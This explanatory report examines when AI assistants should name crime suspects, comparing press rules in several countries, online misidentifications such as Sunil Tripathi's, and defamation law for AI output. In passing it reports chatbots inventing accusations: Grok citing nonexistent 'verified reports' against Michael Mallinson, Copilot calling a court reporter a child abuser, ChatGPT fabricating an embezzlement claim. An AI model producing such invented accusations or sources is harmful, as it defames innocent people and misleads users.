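The position reverses once a suspect is charged. Police forces should then release the person's name, age, address, charge and court date unless there is an exceptional reason not to or a court has restricted reporting. The College once suggested weakening this to say that forces "can" name people they have charged, but it kept "should" after editors objected, as Police Professional's *No changes to police media relations guidance without consultation* reports. The press pushed hard for openness after charge, although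 it accepted a good deal of secrecy before then.

Police guidance on disclosing a suspect's background has also changed. In August 2025, a year after a false name for the Southport attacker spread online, interim guidance encouraged forces to consider giving the ethnicity and nationality of people charged in high-profile cases. The College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025) presents this partly as a response to misinformation. New guidance followed in 2026, after a nine-week consultation, according to the College's *New guidance to provide consistency in information given by police*. Police should now confirm these details at charge in high-profile or sensitive cases, and may consider doing so at arrest, for instance if false rumours are raising community tension.

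Police can clear someone wrongly accused online by releasing a description of the suspect without a name. But a description can also turn suspicion on everyone who fits it. The German press code advises journalists not to mention that a suspect belongs to a minority unless there is a justified public interest, and warns that mentioning it may stir up prejudice.

Under another provision worth copying, a police force that publicizes an arrest and then drops the case should publicize that decision too. Anyone who checks on Tasker a month later can then find an official page about it.

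### Germany wants evidence as well as a source

German courts let the press report a suspicion against a named person if four conditions hold. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, restated them in a case about the Armenian ambassador, the BGH's *Anspruch auf Unterlassung unzulässiger Verdachtsberichterstattungen* (2023):

1. There must be a minimum of evidence that the suspicion is true.
2. The report must not give the impression that the person has already been proved guilty.
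3. The journalist must normally ask the person for a response before publishing.
4. The matter must be serious, and the public must have a real need to know about it.

In 2018 the magazine Der Spiegel and the broadcaster MDR had named the ambassador in reports on the Armenian mafia, relying on a confidential 2008 intelligence report that linked him to people smuggling and called him a senior mafia figure. The judges agreed that the public had an outstanding interest in such a suspicion. But the only concrete fact the outlets offered to support it was that he reportedly owned an expensive property in Yerevan. They also did not mention that Germany's federal police had looked into the smuggling claim and could not verify it. The court accepted that journalists may place more trust in what authorities announce to the public, but it refused to extend that trust to a leaked internal report.

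In October 2025, a Munich appeal court ruled on a news site's report that prosecutors were investigating a named businessman for fraud and for delaying an insolvency filing. The court held that the report was unlawful even though a senior prosecutor had confirmed the investigation (OLG München, *Unzulässige Verdachtsberichterstattung trotz fehlender Darlegung der Unschuld des Anspruchstellers im Verfahren*, 2025). German prosecutors have to open an investigation as soon as the facts suggest that a crime is possible, so the existence of one is very weak evidence of guilt, and the site had no information about the basis for this one.

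The same businessman faced a charge over the sale of a car. Here the judges did find enough evidence, since a trial court had examined the charge and let it go forward. They still stopped the site from naming him in connection with it, because the allegation wasn't serious enough to outweigh the damage to his reputation.

This is a problem for the simplest rule for an assistant, which is to repeat a name whenever an official has confirmed it. The prosecutor's statement was true and on the record, but it showed only that an investigation existed and gave no reason to think the man had done anything.

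Besides answering to the courts, the German press regulates itself through a code, the Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025). Section 8 allows newsrooms to identify a suspect only if the public's legitimate interest outweighs the suspect's. Editors should weigh the strength of the suspicion, the gravity of the accusation, the stage of the proceedings, how well known the suspect is, his earlier conduct and how much he seeks publicity. Facts that usually favour naming include an exceptionally serious crime, a crime committed in full public view, a police appeal for a wanted person, and a conflict between the alleged act and the person's office. The Deutscher Presserat explained that the list is this specific because many newsrooms had asked for concrete criteria, such as how the stage of the case should affect the decision.

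Under the code, journalists may call someone the perpetrator before a verdict only if he has confessed and there is other evidence against him, or if he committed the act in front of the public. The second exception would cover someone who carries out an attack in front of fifty witnesses and dies at the scene. Journalists must label rumours as rumours. If they have reported an investigation and prosecutors drop it, they should report that too, unless the person has good reason not to want this reported. Since the 2025 version, publishers who have signed up to the code are also responsible for AI-generated content. A Munich newspaper that has signed up and prints a chatbot's summary of a murder case is therefore responsible for it, but the company that runs the chatbot has not signed the code.

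A German editor looking at Tasker's case would find the killing serious enough to justify naming him, but would have difficulty with the evidence. The neighbour knows only that police took Tasker away, and the Beacon has added nothing. An arrest suggests stronger grounds for suspicion than the opening of a file, but without knowing about the fuel on Tasker's boots, the editor would have little to show a judge. The editor would probably call him "a 34-year-old man" until a court accepts a charge.

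### The Netherlands and Sweden leave names out by default

Press codes in the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany encourage journalists to protect the identity of suspects and even of people convicted of crimes. The codes are largely voluntary and leave each outlet to decide case by case, but Patterson and Fullerton, writing for Nieman Lab, found that mainstream outlets there rarely identify private individuals, even for major crimes. Reporters use initials, or a first name and an initial. They would call Tasker "Corin T." when he was arrested, and quite possibly still when he was sentenced.

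Journalists in these countries withhold names partly because of the presumption of innocence, but also so that convicted people can resume a normal life, and out of concern for families. An editor at the Dutch news agency ANP, asked why her staff withheld names, replied, "What if he had children?" Many also worry less about secret arrests than Americans do. An official of the Dutch journalists' union told the researchers that "we trust our government".

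The names often remain on the public record, and tabloids and websites sometimes publish them. A Dutch reader who reads one serious newspaper may never see them. An assistant that searches the web may find the one site that published the name, and it will pass on what more careful publishers withheld unless somebody has built in a rule against it.

### The four systems side by side

| System | What permits naming | Seriousness of the crime | Status of the person | Follow-up |
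|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, United States | An arrest, if AP expects to keep covering the case | Decisive: no names in minor briefs, names in murder cases | Plays no part in the minor-crime policy | No name if AP is unlikely to follow the case |
| England and Wales | Normally a charge | Makes little difference before charge | Business leaders and politicians must accept more criticism, but have no automatic exception | Police who publicized an arrest should announce that they have dropped the case |
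| Germany | Some evidence, fair wording, a chance to respond and a public need to know | Favours naming, but also calls for stronger evidence | Favours naming if the alleged act conflicts with the person's office or public role | Outlets that reported an investigation should report its end |
| Netherlands and Sweden | Often nothing, including conviction | Rarely enough by itself for a private person | The main exception, especially for politicians | Usually no name to clear |

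The systems disagree most about how the seriousness of a crime should affect the decision to name a suspect. For AP, murder is a reason to name the suspect. In England, seriousness hardly counts as a reason before charge, since a false suspicion of murder does more damage than a false suspicion of theft. Under German law, a grave crime increases the public's interest in the name, but the OLG München notes that the more an accusation harms someone's reputation, the more evidence a publisher needs. The German approach seems the soundest of the three for an assistant, because users ask most insistently about murders and mass shootings, where a wrong name does the greatest harm.

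### Does anonymity before charge protect the powerful?

Bloomberg's editor-in-chief responded to the ZXC ruling with an editorial titled "U.K. Judges Are Helping the Next Robert Maxwell". Maxwell was a newspaper owner who plundered his employees' pension funds, and the public learned of it only after he died in 1991. The editorial warned that the judgment should "frighten every decent journalist in Britain". McColgan (2022) notes in *Bloomberg v ZXC* that other parts of the press reacted more mildly.

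The complaint has some merit. Members of Parliament had questioned the deals made by ZXC's company for years. Nobody at the company had been charged when the Supreme Court ruled, almost nine years after the investigation became public. In such a case, a starting point that lasts until charge may never end. Enforcing it also takes lawyers, and a regional chief executive can afford them more easily than a man who has just lost his job at a boatyard.

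Defenders of the ruling can point to its limits. If Bloomberg had investigated the deals itself and published its own findings, this judgment would not have prevented publication, although libel law might have. The trial judge also observed that the article did not criticize the investigation. A story showing that officials had delayed the investigation or given in to political pressure would have had a much stronger public-interest justification. The protection also extends to people who are not executives, such as Jefferies, a retired teacher. Hamblen and Stephens accept that someone running part of a large public company must tolerate more criticism than a private person, but they also expect news of an investigation to harm the executive more.

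The reply works less well for small newsrooms without the money to investigate, because police interest in someone may be all they have to report. The clearest example of restraint that shields the powerful is in the Netherlands, where, according to Patterson and Fullerton, reporters often ignore accusations of domestic violence or sexual harassment against politicians and celebrities because they consider such matters private.

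Very little of this applies to Tasker, who has no power that anyone needs to check, but it does apply to a minister suspected of taking bribes. Journalists in all ten countries agreed that the public needs to know when politicians face accusations connected with their official duties. A blanket ban on naming anyone before charge would prevent an assistant from telling users about even a widely reported scandal. The German criterion avoids this problem because it requires the alleged act to relate to the person's public role, so fame alone is not enough.

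### Which of these rules an assistant can follow

An AI assistant can follow several of these rules just by searching and being careful about what it says. It can check whether the suspect has been charged and whether a police statement gives the name. It can leave private people out of answers about petty crime and omit links that would identify them. It can keep to the German distinction between a suspect and a perpetrator. It can also apply the rules of the country where the investigation is taking place, so that a user in Minneapolis who asks about an arrest in Manchester gets the answer a Manchester newspaper would give.

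An assistant could follow up on cases better than AP does, since it can check the news each time a user asks. But a user who reads Tasker's name on Monday and doesn't ask again won't hear on Friday that the police have released him.

Judging evidence is harder, because an assistant normally sees only the finished article. The reporter in the Dresden part of the Munich case had talked to an unpaid supplier several times and had seen the invoices, the lawyers' letters, the messages and the criminal complaint. An assistant can check whether an article describes any evidence and whether a court has accepted a charge, but it can't tell a careful reporter's summary from a careless one's if both are written with equal confidence.

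A person has to carry out the duty to seek a suspect's response. German courts normally make this a condition of publishing, which is reasonable because the suspect may have an alibi or share his name with the man the police actually arrested. An AI agent could email Tasker, but he is in a cell and the user expects an answer within seconds. If 10,000 people asked about the fire, he might also receive 10,000 requests for comment, whereas a reporter has to contact him only once for every reader to benefit. An assistant can check whether anyone sought his response. The Beacon's article includes no comment from Tasker or his lawyer, and no sign that the site tried to reach either of them.

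## What happened when online crowds named suspects?

People on forums and social networks named suspects long before AI assistants did. They did it in public, so researchers and reporters could often work out who gave a name first and how it spread. That is rarely possible with an assistant's private answers.

### Sunil Tripathi and the Boston Marathon bombing

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Three days later, the FBI published photographs of two men it could not identify and asked the public for help. Users of Reddit, a discussion forum site, were already searching pictures of the scene for suspicious faces.

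Some people thought one of the men in the FBI's photographs looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing since March 16. His family had been publicizing his disappearance and had set up a Facebook page, hoping he would see it. By 7:40pm, people on Twitter, including a former classmate, were pointing out the resemblance. One early poster acknowledged that the photographs were too grainy to be sure. Nine minutes later, someone else called Tripathi one of the bombers and added "I'm calling it". Reddit users also discussed the idea in a growing thread.

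Angry strangers began posting on the family's page, and the family took it down shortly after 10pm, according to KPBS (2013). At least one Twitter user found its disappearance "weird".

At 2:42am, a Twitter user who had been following the rumour praised everyone for trying to "be right, not first". A minute later he tweeted that Boston police had identified two suspects, Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi, according to International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*. Another user soon attributed the names to police scanner traffic, which many people were listening to that night. Nobody on the scanner had mentioned Tripathi, and CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) traces Mulugeta's name to an officer who had spelled out the surname, "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in a message unrelated to the bombing.

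Reporters from several large news organizations then started calling the family. Tripathi's sister missed 58 calls between 3 and 4am. One reporter left her a voicemail stating as fact that her brother had been identified on the scanner as a potential suspect.

### How the rumour outran its correction

Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, collected 10.6 million tweets from the week after the bombing and categorized the 29,416 that contained Tripathi's first or last name. Until about 2am, one to three tweets a minute linked him to the bombing, and most of them were speculative. Between 2:40 and 3am, the number of false tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690.

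A later paper from the same research group, *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015), sorted the tweets more finely and classed 520 of the first 725 as speculation. But over the whole period, 19,024 tweets stated the accusation as fact, 2,620 speculated and 1,222 passed it on with some doubt. Overnight, people had begun citing the police scanner as the source, though the photographs were no clearer. Those who repeated the rumour had no easy way to discover that the scanner report did not exist. Grok also gave the rumour about Michael Mallinson an imaginary source when it cited "verified reports".

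Corrections started early but stayed rare for hours. At 3:20am, one user objected that the scanner had described the missing suspect as white. Corrections nearly matched the false tweets in number at 5:21am, as people quoted an NBC statement that Tripathi was not a suspect. They overtook the false tweets at 6:48am, almost four hours after the rumour peaked and minutes after the FBI and news outlets named Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. In total, Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the rumour and 4,485 that corrected it, a ratio of about five to one.

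Of the three rumours in the study, the Tripathi rumour had the lowest ratio of false tweets to corrections, at five to one. The ratio was 44 to one for a false story about a girl who died running the marathon, and 18 to one for the theory that the US government was behind the attack. People correcting that theory seemed to be talking to each other rather than to those who believed it. The Tripathi rumour probably drew proportionally more corrections because the authorities named somebody else, which made it easy to disprove. An earlier study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile had found about as many corrections as false tweets, and some researchers had hoped that crowds would correct themselves.

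These counts are missing some data from the busiest periods, and they don't show whether people who saw the accusation also saw a correction. Another study, which covered four false rumours from the bombing and Hurricane Sandy, found that 86% to 91% of active Twitter users spread them, according to Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods*. The study would have missed anyone who read a rumour, doubted it and kept quiet.

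The search for Tripathi ended on April 23, when his body was found. He had killed himself on the day he went missing, a month before the bombing.

### Las Vegas and Los Angeles: when a company spreads the name

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired on a concert crowd. The police withheld his name at first but said they were looking for a woman named Marilou Danley. Users of 4chan, an anonymous forum, looked her up on Facebook, found her former husband, Geary Danley, and decided that he was the gunman. They had no evidence beyond the marriage. His Facebook page also suggested that he was a liberal, which made him an appealing culprit to many of the users. The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing website, soon published the accusation.

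Some people who then searched for Danley's name on Google saw a 4chan thread accusing him listed under "Top Stories". Google said the thread had appeared briefly and for a small number of searches, and that its software had replaced it within hours. By then the police had named Stephen Paddock, whom they had found dead in his hotel room.

Hardly anyone had written about Geary Danley before that night, so a search for his name returned little except the accusation. Google's ranking also favours recent pages when a subject is suddenly in the news. Users who saw the thread had no reason to think that "Top Stories" could include posts from an anonymous forum.

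In May 2021 the company behind Citizen, an app that alerts people to nearby emergencies, led a search for a suspect itself. After a wildfire in the Pacific Palisades area of Los Angeles that the authorities suspected was arson, Citizen broadcast a man's name and photograph and offered $30,000 for information leading to his arrest. Internal messages that Vice later published showed the chief executive, Andrew Frame, urging employees on. The police questioned the man, released him for lack of evidence and arrested someone else.

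Citizen withdrew the photograph and the reward, and admitted that it had posted them without formally coordinating with the authorities. Calling them first might have prevented the mistake. A forum moderator might have removed such a post, but the person who could have stopped Citizen's broadcast was pushing for it.

### Southport: an invented name

On July 29, 2024, an attacker stabbed three girls to death at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police arrested a 17-year-old but did not name him because of his age. Within hours, X users named the attacker as "Ali Al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. Channel3Now, a website that looked like an American news channel, also published the name, which gave later posts a source to cite.

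The name was invented and belonged to nobody involved in the case, so the accusation fell on Muslims and asylum seekers in general rather than on one wrongly accused person such as Sunil Tripathi. The next day the police announced that the name was wrong. That evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport and injured dozens of police officers, and riots followed in other towns.

The police could say that a name was wrong, but they still couldn't release the attacker's name. On August 1, a judge allowed the media to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana, who was born in Cardiff and was days away from turning 18. One of the judge's reasons was that continued secrecy would let others spread misinformation. Rudakubana pleaded guilty in January 2025.

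Southport is the hardest of these cases for anyone who favours strict secrecy before a verdict. Officials withheld the suspect's name to protect a child's identity, as the law intended, but millions of people wanted to know who the suspect was, and a fabricated name was circulating. Releasing the real name earlier might have prevented some of the disorder, although some rioters may not have cared which name was right.

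### Idaho: a professor accused by tarot

In November 2022, someone murdered four University of Idaho students in the town of Moscow. Ashley Guillard, a TikTok creator in Texas, accused Rebecca Scofield, who chaired the university's history department, of arranging the killings and of having a relationship with a student. Guillard's accusations, which she based on tarot cards, drew millions of views, according to KIVI, a local television station.

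Scofield sued in December 2022, while the killings were still unsolved. At the end of that month, police arrested Bryan Kohberger, a doctoral student at a nearby university, who pleaded guilty to the murders in 2025. In June 2024, a federal judge ruled for Scofield, leaving only the damages to be decided. A jury awarded her $10 million in February 2026.

The jury attributed $6.5 million to the murder accusation and $3.5 million to the claim about a relationship. Newser's *Idaho Professor Wins $10M From Tarot Card Reader* (2026) reports that $7.5 million of the total was punitive, meant to punish Guillard rather than compensate Scofield. Idaho Education News notes that the award far exceeded what Scofield had asked for.

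Scofield testified that she felt she had lost ownership of "my face and my name", according to East Idaho News' *Tarot TikToker must pay $10M to professor she accused in Moscow murders*. Most viewers probably didn't think tarot cards could solve a murder, but a few believers were enough to frighten her, and even the doubters learned her name and what she was supposed to have done.

The former American football player Terrell Owens is also being sued, over an Instagram post demanding the arrest of three men after the death of a student, Nolan Wells, according to International Business Times UK's *Terrell Owens Sued Over 'Arrest Them' Post* (2026). A grand jury found no evidence of a crime in that death, so there may have been no culprit to name.

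### Brown University: a false accusation

On Saturday, December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two students and injured nine others at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. The police released images of a man they wanted to identify. On Monday, an anonymous X account posted the name and photograph of a Palestinian student at Brown beside one of these images (Cercone, 2025, *Brown University shooting*, PolitiFact). The posts got hundreds of thousands of views.

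Other users claimed that the student's gait matched the gunman's, or that the police had already identified him. Then they noticed that Brown had removed web pages mentioning him, and influencers with millions of followers asked what the university was hiding. Muslim Advocates (2025), a group that represented him, explained that removing pages is a standard precaution when strangers are spreading someone's personal details online. The accusation had therefore prompted the removals that made it look stronger, much as angry posts had led the Tripathis to take down their page twelve years earlier.

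The commentator Jack Posobiec said a source had told him the police were looking into the student. The student's lawyers later said they had answered investigators' questions about where he was that day. But in a case this prominent, the police may check a name simply because many people are repeating it.

On Tuesday the state's attorney general, Peter Neronha, warned against speculation and said that if the name were relevant to the investigation, police would be out looking for that person. His statement suggested, without naming the student, that he was not a suspect. Meanwhile, the student was receiving death threats. On Thursday night officials identified the gunman as Claudio Neves Valente, a 48-year-old who had briefly studied at Brown 25 years earlier, and said they had found him dead in New Hampshire.

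Some accusers then quietly deleted their posts, while others carried on as if nothing had happened, according to DiResta's *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine*. The account that had started the rumour told the student, "I never said it was you", and wished him luck. Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025) says such influencers extremely rarely issue corrections. The head of the state police said the rumours had complicated the investigation.

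### The tip that helped

The most important lead in the same investigation also came from social media. The Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026) reproduces a post from Reddit's Providence forum. Its writer did not name anyone, but he urged the police to look into "a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental", and explained exactly where it had been parked. He had seen the man unlock the car with a key fob, approach it, back away and lock it again.

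Other Reddit users urged him to tell the FBI, and he replied that he had, according to CBS News' *Tipster using Reddit was key in cracking Brown University shooting case*. The police record instead shows that an anonymous person told the tip centre about the post on December 16, and investigators obtained a copy.

The police went back to their surveillance footage and found a Nissan. They also had video of an unknown man meeting the suspect near the spot the post described. On December 17 they published the man's picture and asked him to come forward. He approached officers that evening, said he had written the post, and gave a recorded interview. They call him "John".

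John had first noticed the suspect in a bathroom of the engineering building, about two hours before the shooting, dressed too lightly for the weather (Michigan Public (2025)). John met him again outside, stood about two feet from him, and asked why he was circling the block. Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* reports that number-plate cameras had recorded the car in the area 14 times, and that the plate led police to a car rental office in Boston, whose records gave them the name Claudio Neves Valente.

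Officials credited John with breaking the case open, but he supplied only one piece of the evidence. The City of Providence's *Independent review finds Providence response highly effective* emphasizes that several independent kinds of evidence pointed to the same suspect. Federal investigators traced the suspect to a storage facility through his finances, and DNA from his body matched DNA on ballistic evidence from the scene.

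### Why John's post was useful

John had been there, and his post mentioned the Nissan, which none of the videos released by then showed. Trees had also hidden the parked car from nearby cameras. The people who accused the student were comparing pictures that everyone could see, so more people doing the same would have added no information.

Detectives could check what John said about the Nissan because they had footage to compare it with, and a car can be traced through records in a way that a resemblance can't. If he had been wrong, they would have wasted some time and perhaps questioned a tourist from Florida. The tourist might never have known why, but he would not have received death threats from strangers.

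John also left it to people with access to the rental records to name the suspect. An online crowd might easily have accused John himself. The video showed him with the suspect shortly before the shooting, and a review for the university later described him as a frequent trespasser in the building, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *External review finds Dec. 13 shooting likely could not have been prevented* (2026). The police had good reason to interview him before deciding what his behaviour meant, and they still haven't published his full name.

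John's tip is famous because it worked, so it doesn't show that posting clues in public generally works well. The gunman could have read the Reddit post and abandoned the car. A private message to the tip line would have given detectives the same facts without that risk. The police also received far more tips than they could easily handle and spent a lot of time on another lead that seemed credible but went nowhere, according to Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026).

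In this case, the FBI offered $50,000 for information about a man it had not identified, which encouraged witnesses to describe what they had seen, whereas Citizen offered money for the capture of a man it had already named.

### The rules communities adopted

In 2013, Reddit already banned posting personal information because attempts to identify someone often picked out innocent people, according to a Reddit statement quoted by The World (2016). The ban did not protect Tripathi because nobody enforced it quickly enough against thousands of excited users. Reddit closed the bomb-hunting forum and apologized, according to BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*.

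Other communities have made the rule more specific:

- **Wikipedia** presumes that a living person accused of a crime is innocent until a court convicts them. If the person isn't a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that they committed a crime, or even that someone has accused them of one, unless there is a conviction. This applies to every article, and a reliable newspaper report of an arrest does not settle the question.
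- **Websleuths**, a forum where amateurs discuss crimes, forbids members to accuse people whom the police have not named as suspects or persons of interest. Members can discuss evidence at length, but they may not pick a relative or neighbour and start investigating.
- **The Sedition Hunters**, volunteers who identify people in footage of the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, publish pictures of unidentified people under nicknames. When they think they know a name, they send it to the FBI and don't post it.

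Wikipedia's rule is the strictest, which is workable for an encyclopedia because few people depend on it to learn about a fugitive. The rule also leaves editors some discretion, so private people's names do appear before a verdict in articles about notorious crimes. The Websleuths rule is easier for a moderator to apply because it depends on whether the police have named the person. It would have protected Tripathi, Danley, Scofield and the Brown student, but it doesn't protect someone the police have wrongly named.

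In the days after the Capitol attack, people online wrongly identified a retired Chicago firefighter as the man who had thrown a fire extinguisher at police officers. He had been in Chicago at the time. The Sedition Hunters, volunteers who had seen this happen, later compared footage in public, which crowds do well, but sent names only to investigators. Their work contributed to many prosecutions, though they had to trust the FBI to act, and some of the people they named were not arrested for months or years.

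### What an assistant has in common with a crowd

An assistant without access to police files is in much the same position as the people who accused the student at Brown. It can read what others have posted and compare published pictures, but it has seen nothing firsthand. It can also mistake repetition for confirmation. If a forum in Port Ellery accuses Edda Vollmer of burning down her boatyard and forty websites copy the claim, a search finds forty pages that all rest on one guess. Like Google's "Top Stories" in 2017, an assistant can make that guess look more credible than it did on the forum.

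A large crowd may include a witness like John, who was on the street that afternoon and saw a man backing away from a car. That possibility is the best argument for letting people talk about unresolved cases at all. An assistant can't get a memory like that by searching, but it can tell a user who has one how to reach the police.

Crowds also include people who dispute a rumour. The user who wrote at 3:20am that no such thing had been said on the scanner was outnumbered, but anyone following the rumour could have come across his tweet. Someone who gets Vollmer's name from an assistant doesn't see replies from other users who doubt it.

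An assistant, however, has no followers to impress or earlier accusation to defend. Its developer can also apply a rule to every answer at once, whereas Reddit's moderators had to deal with thousands of posts individually.

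## When is a false accusation by an assistant defamation?

Ashley Guillard owes a professor $10 million for telling TikTok viewers that the professor had arranged four murders. When an assistant makes up a similar accusation, nobody at the company behind the assistant has written or read it. The person accused can still sue the company for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Written defamation is called libel. Privacy law in England can also protect suspects who haven't been charged, and Europeans can complain under data protection law, but the court cases over AI accusations have mostly been about defamation.

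### The elements, applied to one answer

Suppose a user in Port Ellery asks who burned down the boatyard, and an assistant answers that Piers Lanyon, a newspaper reporter, did it. To win a defamation suit against the assistant's company in an American court, Lanyon generally has to show that the company made a false statement of fact about him, that the statement reached someone else, that the company was at fault, and that he suffered harm.

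An assistant's false accusation is a false statement of fact. Adding "probably" would not protect it, because the US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact. An accurate statement that police suspect someone is much safer. Richard Jewell's estate lost its libel case against the Atlanta Journal-Constitution in 2011 because a Georgia appeals court held that the paper's articles were substantially true when they appeared. Investigators had suspected him, although they were wrong.

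Readers must also be able to tell whom the statement is about. This is usually easy when the user has typed a name, but harder when people share that name. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* gives the hypothetical example of a reporter who asks an assistant about a college football player and gets the arrest record of another player with the same name. The facts are true of the other player, but the reporter would naturally apply them to the one they asked about.

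Publication requires only one reader besides the person accused, so a private answer to a single user can be enough. But if Lanyon finds the accusation by asking about himself, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen did, he has no claim unless someone else has also received it. The company may have records of what its assistant told other users, but Lanyon would normally have to sue and get far enough in the case to demand them.

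The harm a plaintiff must prove varies by jurisdiction. In Delaware, someone falsely accused of a serious crime can sue for defamation per se, without having to prove specific financial losses. Tennessee does not recognize this doctrine but accepts emotional distress as harm, as the Delaware judge Adams explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). England requires actual or likely serious harm to reputation. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media law blog Inforrm, expects that to be hard to show if only one person saw the assistant's answer and didn't believe it. Lanyon would have a better case if that person were his editor and did believe it.

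### Why a private person has to prove less

In American defamation law, public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It does not require spite. The Supreme Court set this standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) so that fear of lawsuits would not silence criticism of them, and later extended it to other public figures. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than most civil claims require.

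The Court declined to extend the standard to private people in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), after a magazine had falsely claimed that a Chicago lawyer had a criminal record. States may let private people win by proving a lesser fault, usually negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). The Court reasoned that public figures can usually get the press to carry their reply, and that they have generally chosen a life that invites scrutiny. The argument about replies is weaker for assistants, since even a celebrity can't reply to thousands of private answers she has never seen.

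If the subject is of public concern, such as a fatal fire, a private person who proves only negligence must also show actual injury. Presumed and punitive damages in such a case require proof of actual malice.

The Supreme Court said in *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979) that being a suspect doesn't by itself make someone a public figure, so Corin Tasker would probably remain a private person even if every newspaper in the country named him. But a Georgia court treated Jewell as a public figure on the subject of the Atlanta bombing because he had given interviews about it. A witness who talks to reporters after a crime may therefore have more to prove if an assistant later mistakes him for the culprit.

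Either standard is awkward to apply to an assistant. At a newspaper, a court can ask what the reporter and editor knew. Adams writes that a plaintiff suing a company has to "bring home" actual malice to the people responsible for the publication, but nobody at an AI company reads the answer about Lanyon before the user does. The simplest way to show that someone at the company knew the answer was false is to show that Lanyon had already told them.

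### Reporting what officials have said

People who repeat a libel are normally as liable as the person who started it. If an assistant correctly reports that forum users accuse Edda Vollmer of arson, the company can't defend itself just by showing that the posts exist.

The fair report privilege protects a fair and accurate report of an official document or proceeding, even if the accusation in it turns out to be wrong. States differ on what qualifies. A report of an indictment or a hearing in open court is usually protected, but a report of an officer's informal remarks may not be. Many courts also expect the report to make its official source clear. If an assistant answers "the police chief says officers have arrested Corin Tasker on suspicion of arson", the company behind it would have a good argument for the privilege, though courts have hardly tested whether AI companies can use it.

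Two related lawsuits turn on the difference between reporting an accusation and reporting a court's finding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling crypto assets without registering them. A federal court found against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he then settled without admitting or denying them. Grybniak alleges that AI products from Google and X gave users answers stating that federal court rulings had held him responsible for fraud. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who tracks such cases on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses the suits in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). He thinks a sample answer from Grok correctly attributed the fraud accusation to the SEC but apparently was wrong to attribute it to a court.

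An assistant that described Tasker's arrest as a conviction would be making a kind of mistake newspapers also make. Volokh notes that defamation claims against newspapers over such mistakes are common.

### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, bars treating online services as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. Because of it, the owner of a Port Ellery forum normally isn't liable when someone accuses Vollmer there, though the accuser can be. It would also have helped Google when its "Top Stories" showed a 4chan thread accusing Geary Danley of the Las Vegas shooting.

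An AI company can argue that its assistant passes on what others have written, because the model learned from their text and its search summaries condense their pages. But under Section 230, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. When Copilot falsely described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as a child abuser, no website had made that claim. In their discussion *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) take the view that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

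That seems right for invented accusations, but answers based on a web search may mix borrowed and new material. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that the result depends on technical details of how a system works. An assistant that quotes a forum post word for word and links to it acts much like a search engine. When Grok falsely accused Michael Mallinson of killing Charlie Kirk, it took the name from another account but added the claim of "verified reports" itself, which would be hard to blame on anyone else.

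Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's lawsuit with arguments about publication, actual malice and damages. It didn't rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who knew better

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but after more attempts it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The lawsuit made no such accusation. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and never published it, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

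Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial after both sides have gathered evidence. She gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself.

She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it mattered that ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't read the document, that the terms of use said answers might be inaccurate, that he had a copy of the real complaint, and that he quickly recognized the fabrication. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl also knew that the model's information ended before the lawsuit.

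The second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent company would not release a system that invents statements about people. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistakes, and Walters did not rebut this. Cason also considered Walters a public figure, at least on gun rights, and found no actual malice.

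Finally, Walters had no damages to recover, since the only reader hadn't believed the accusation. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction.

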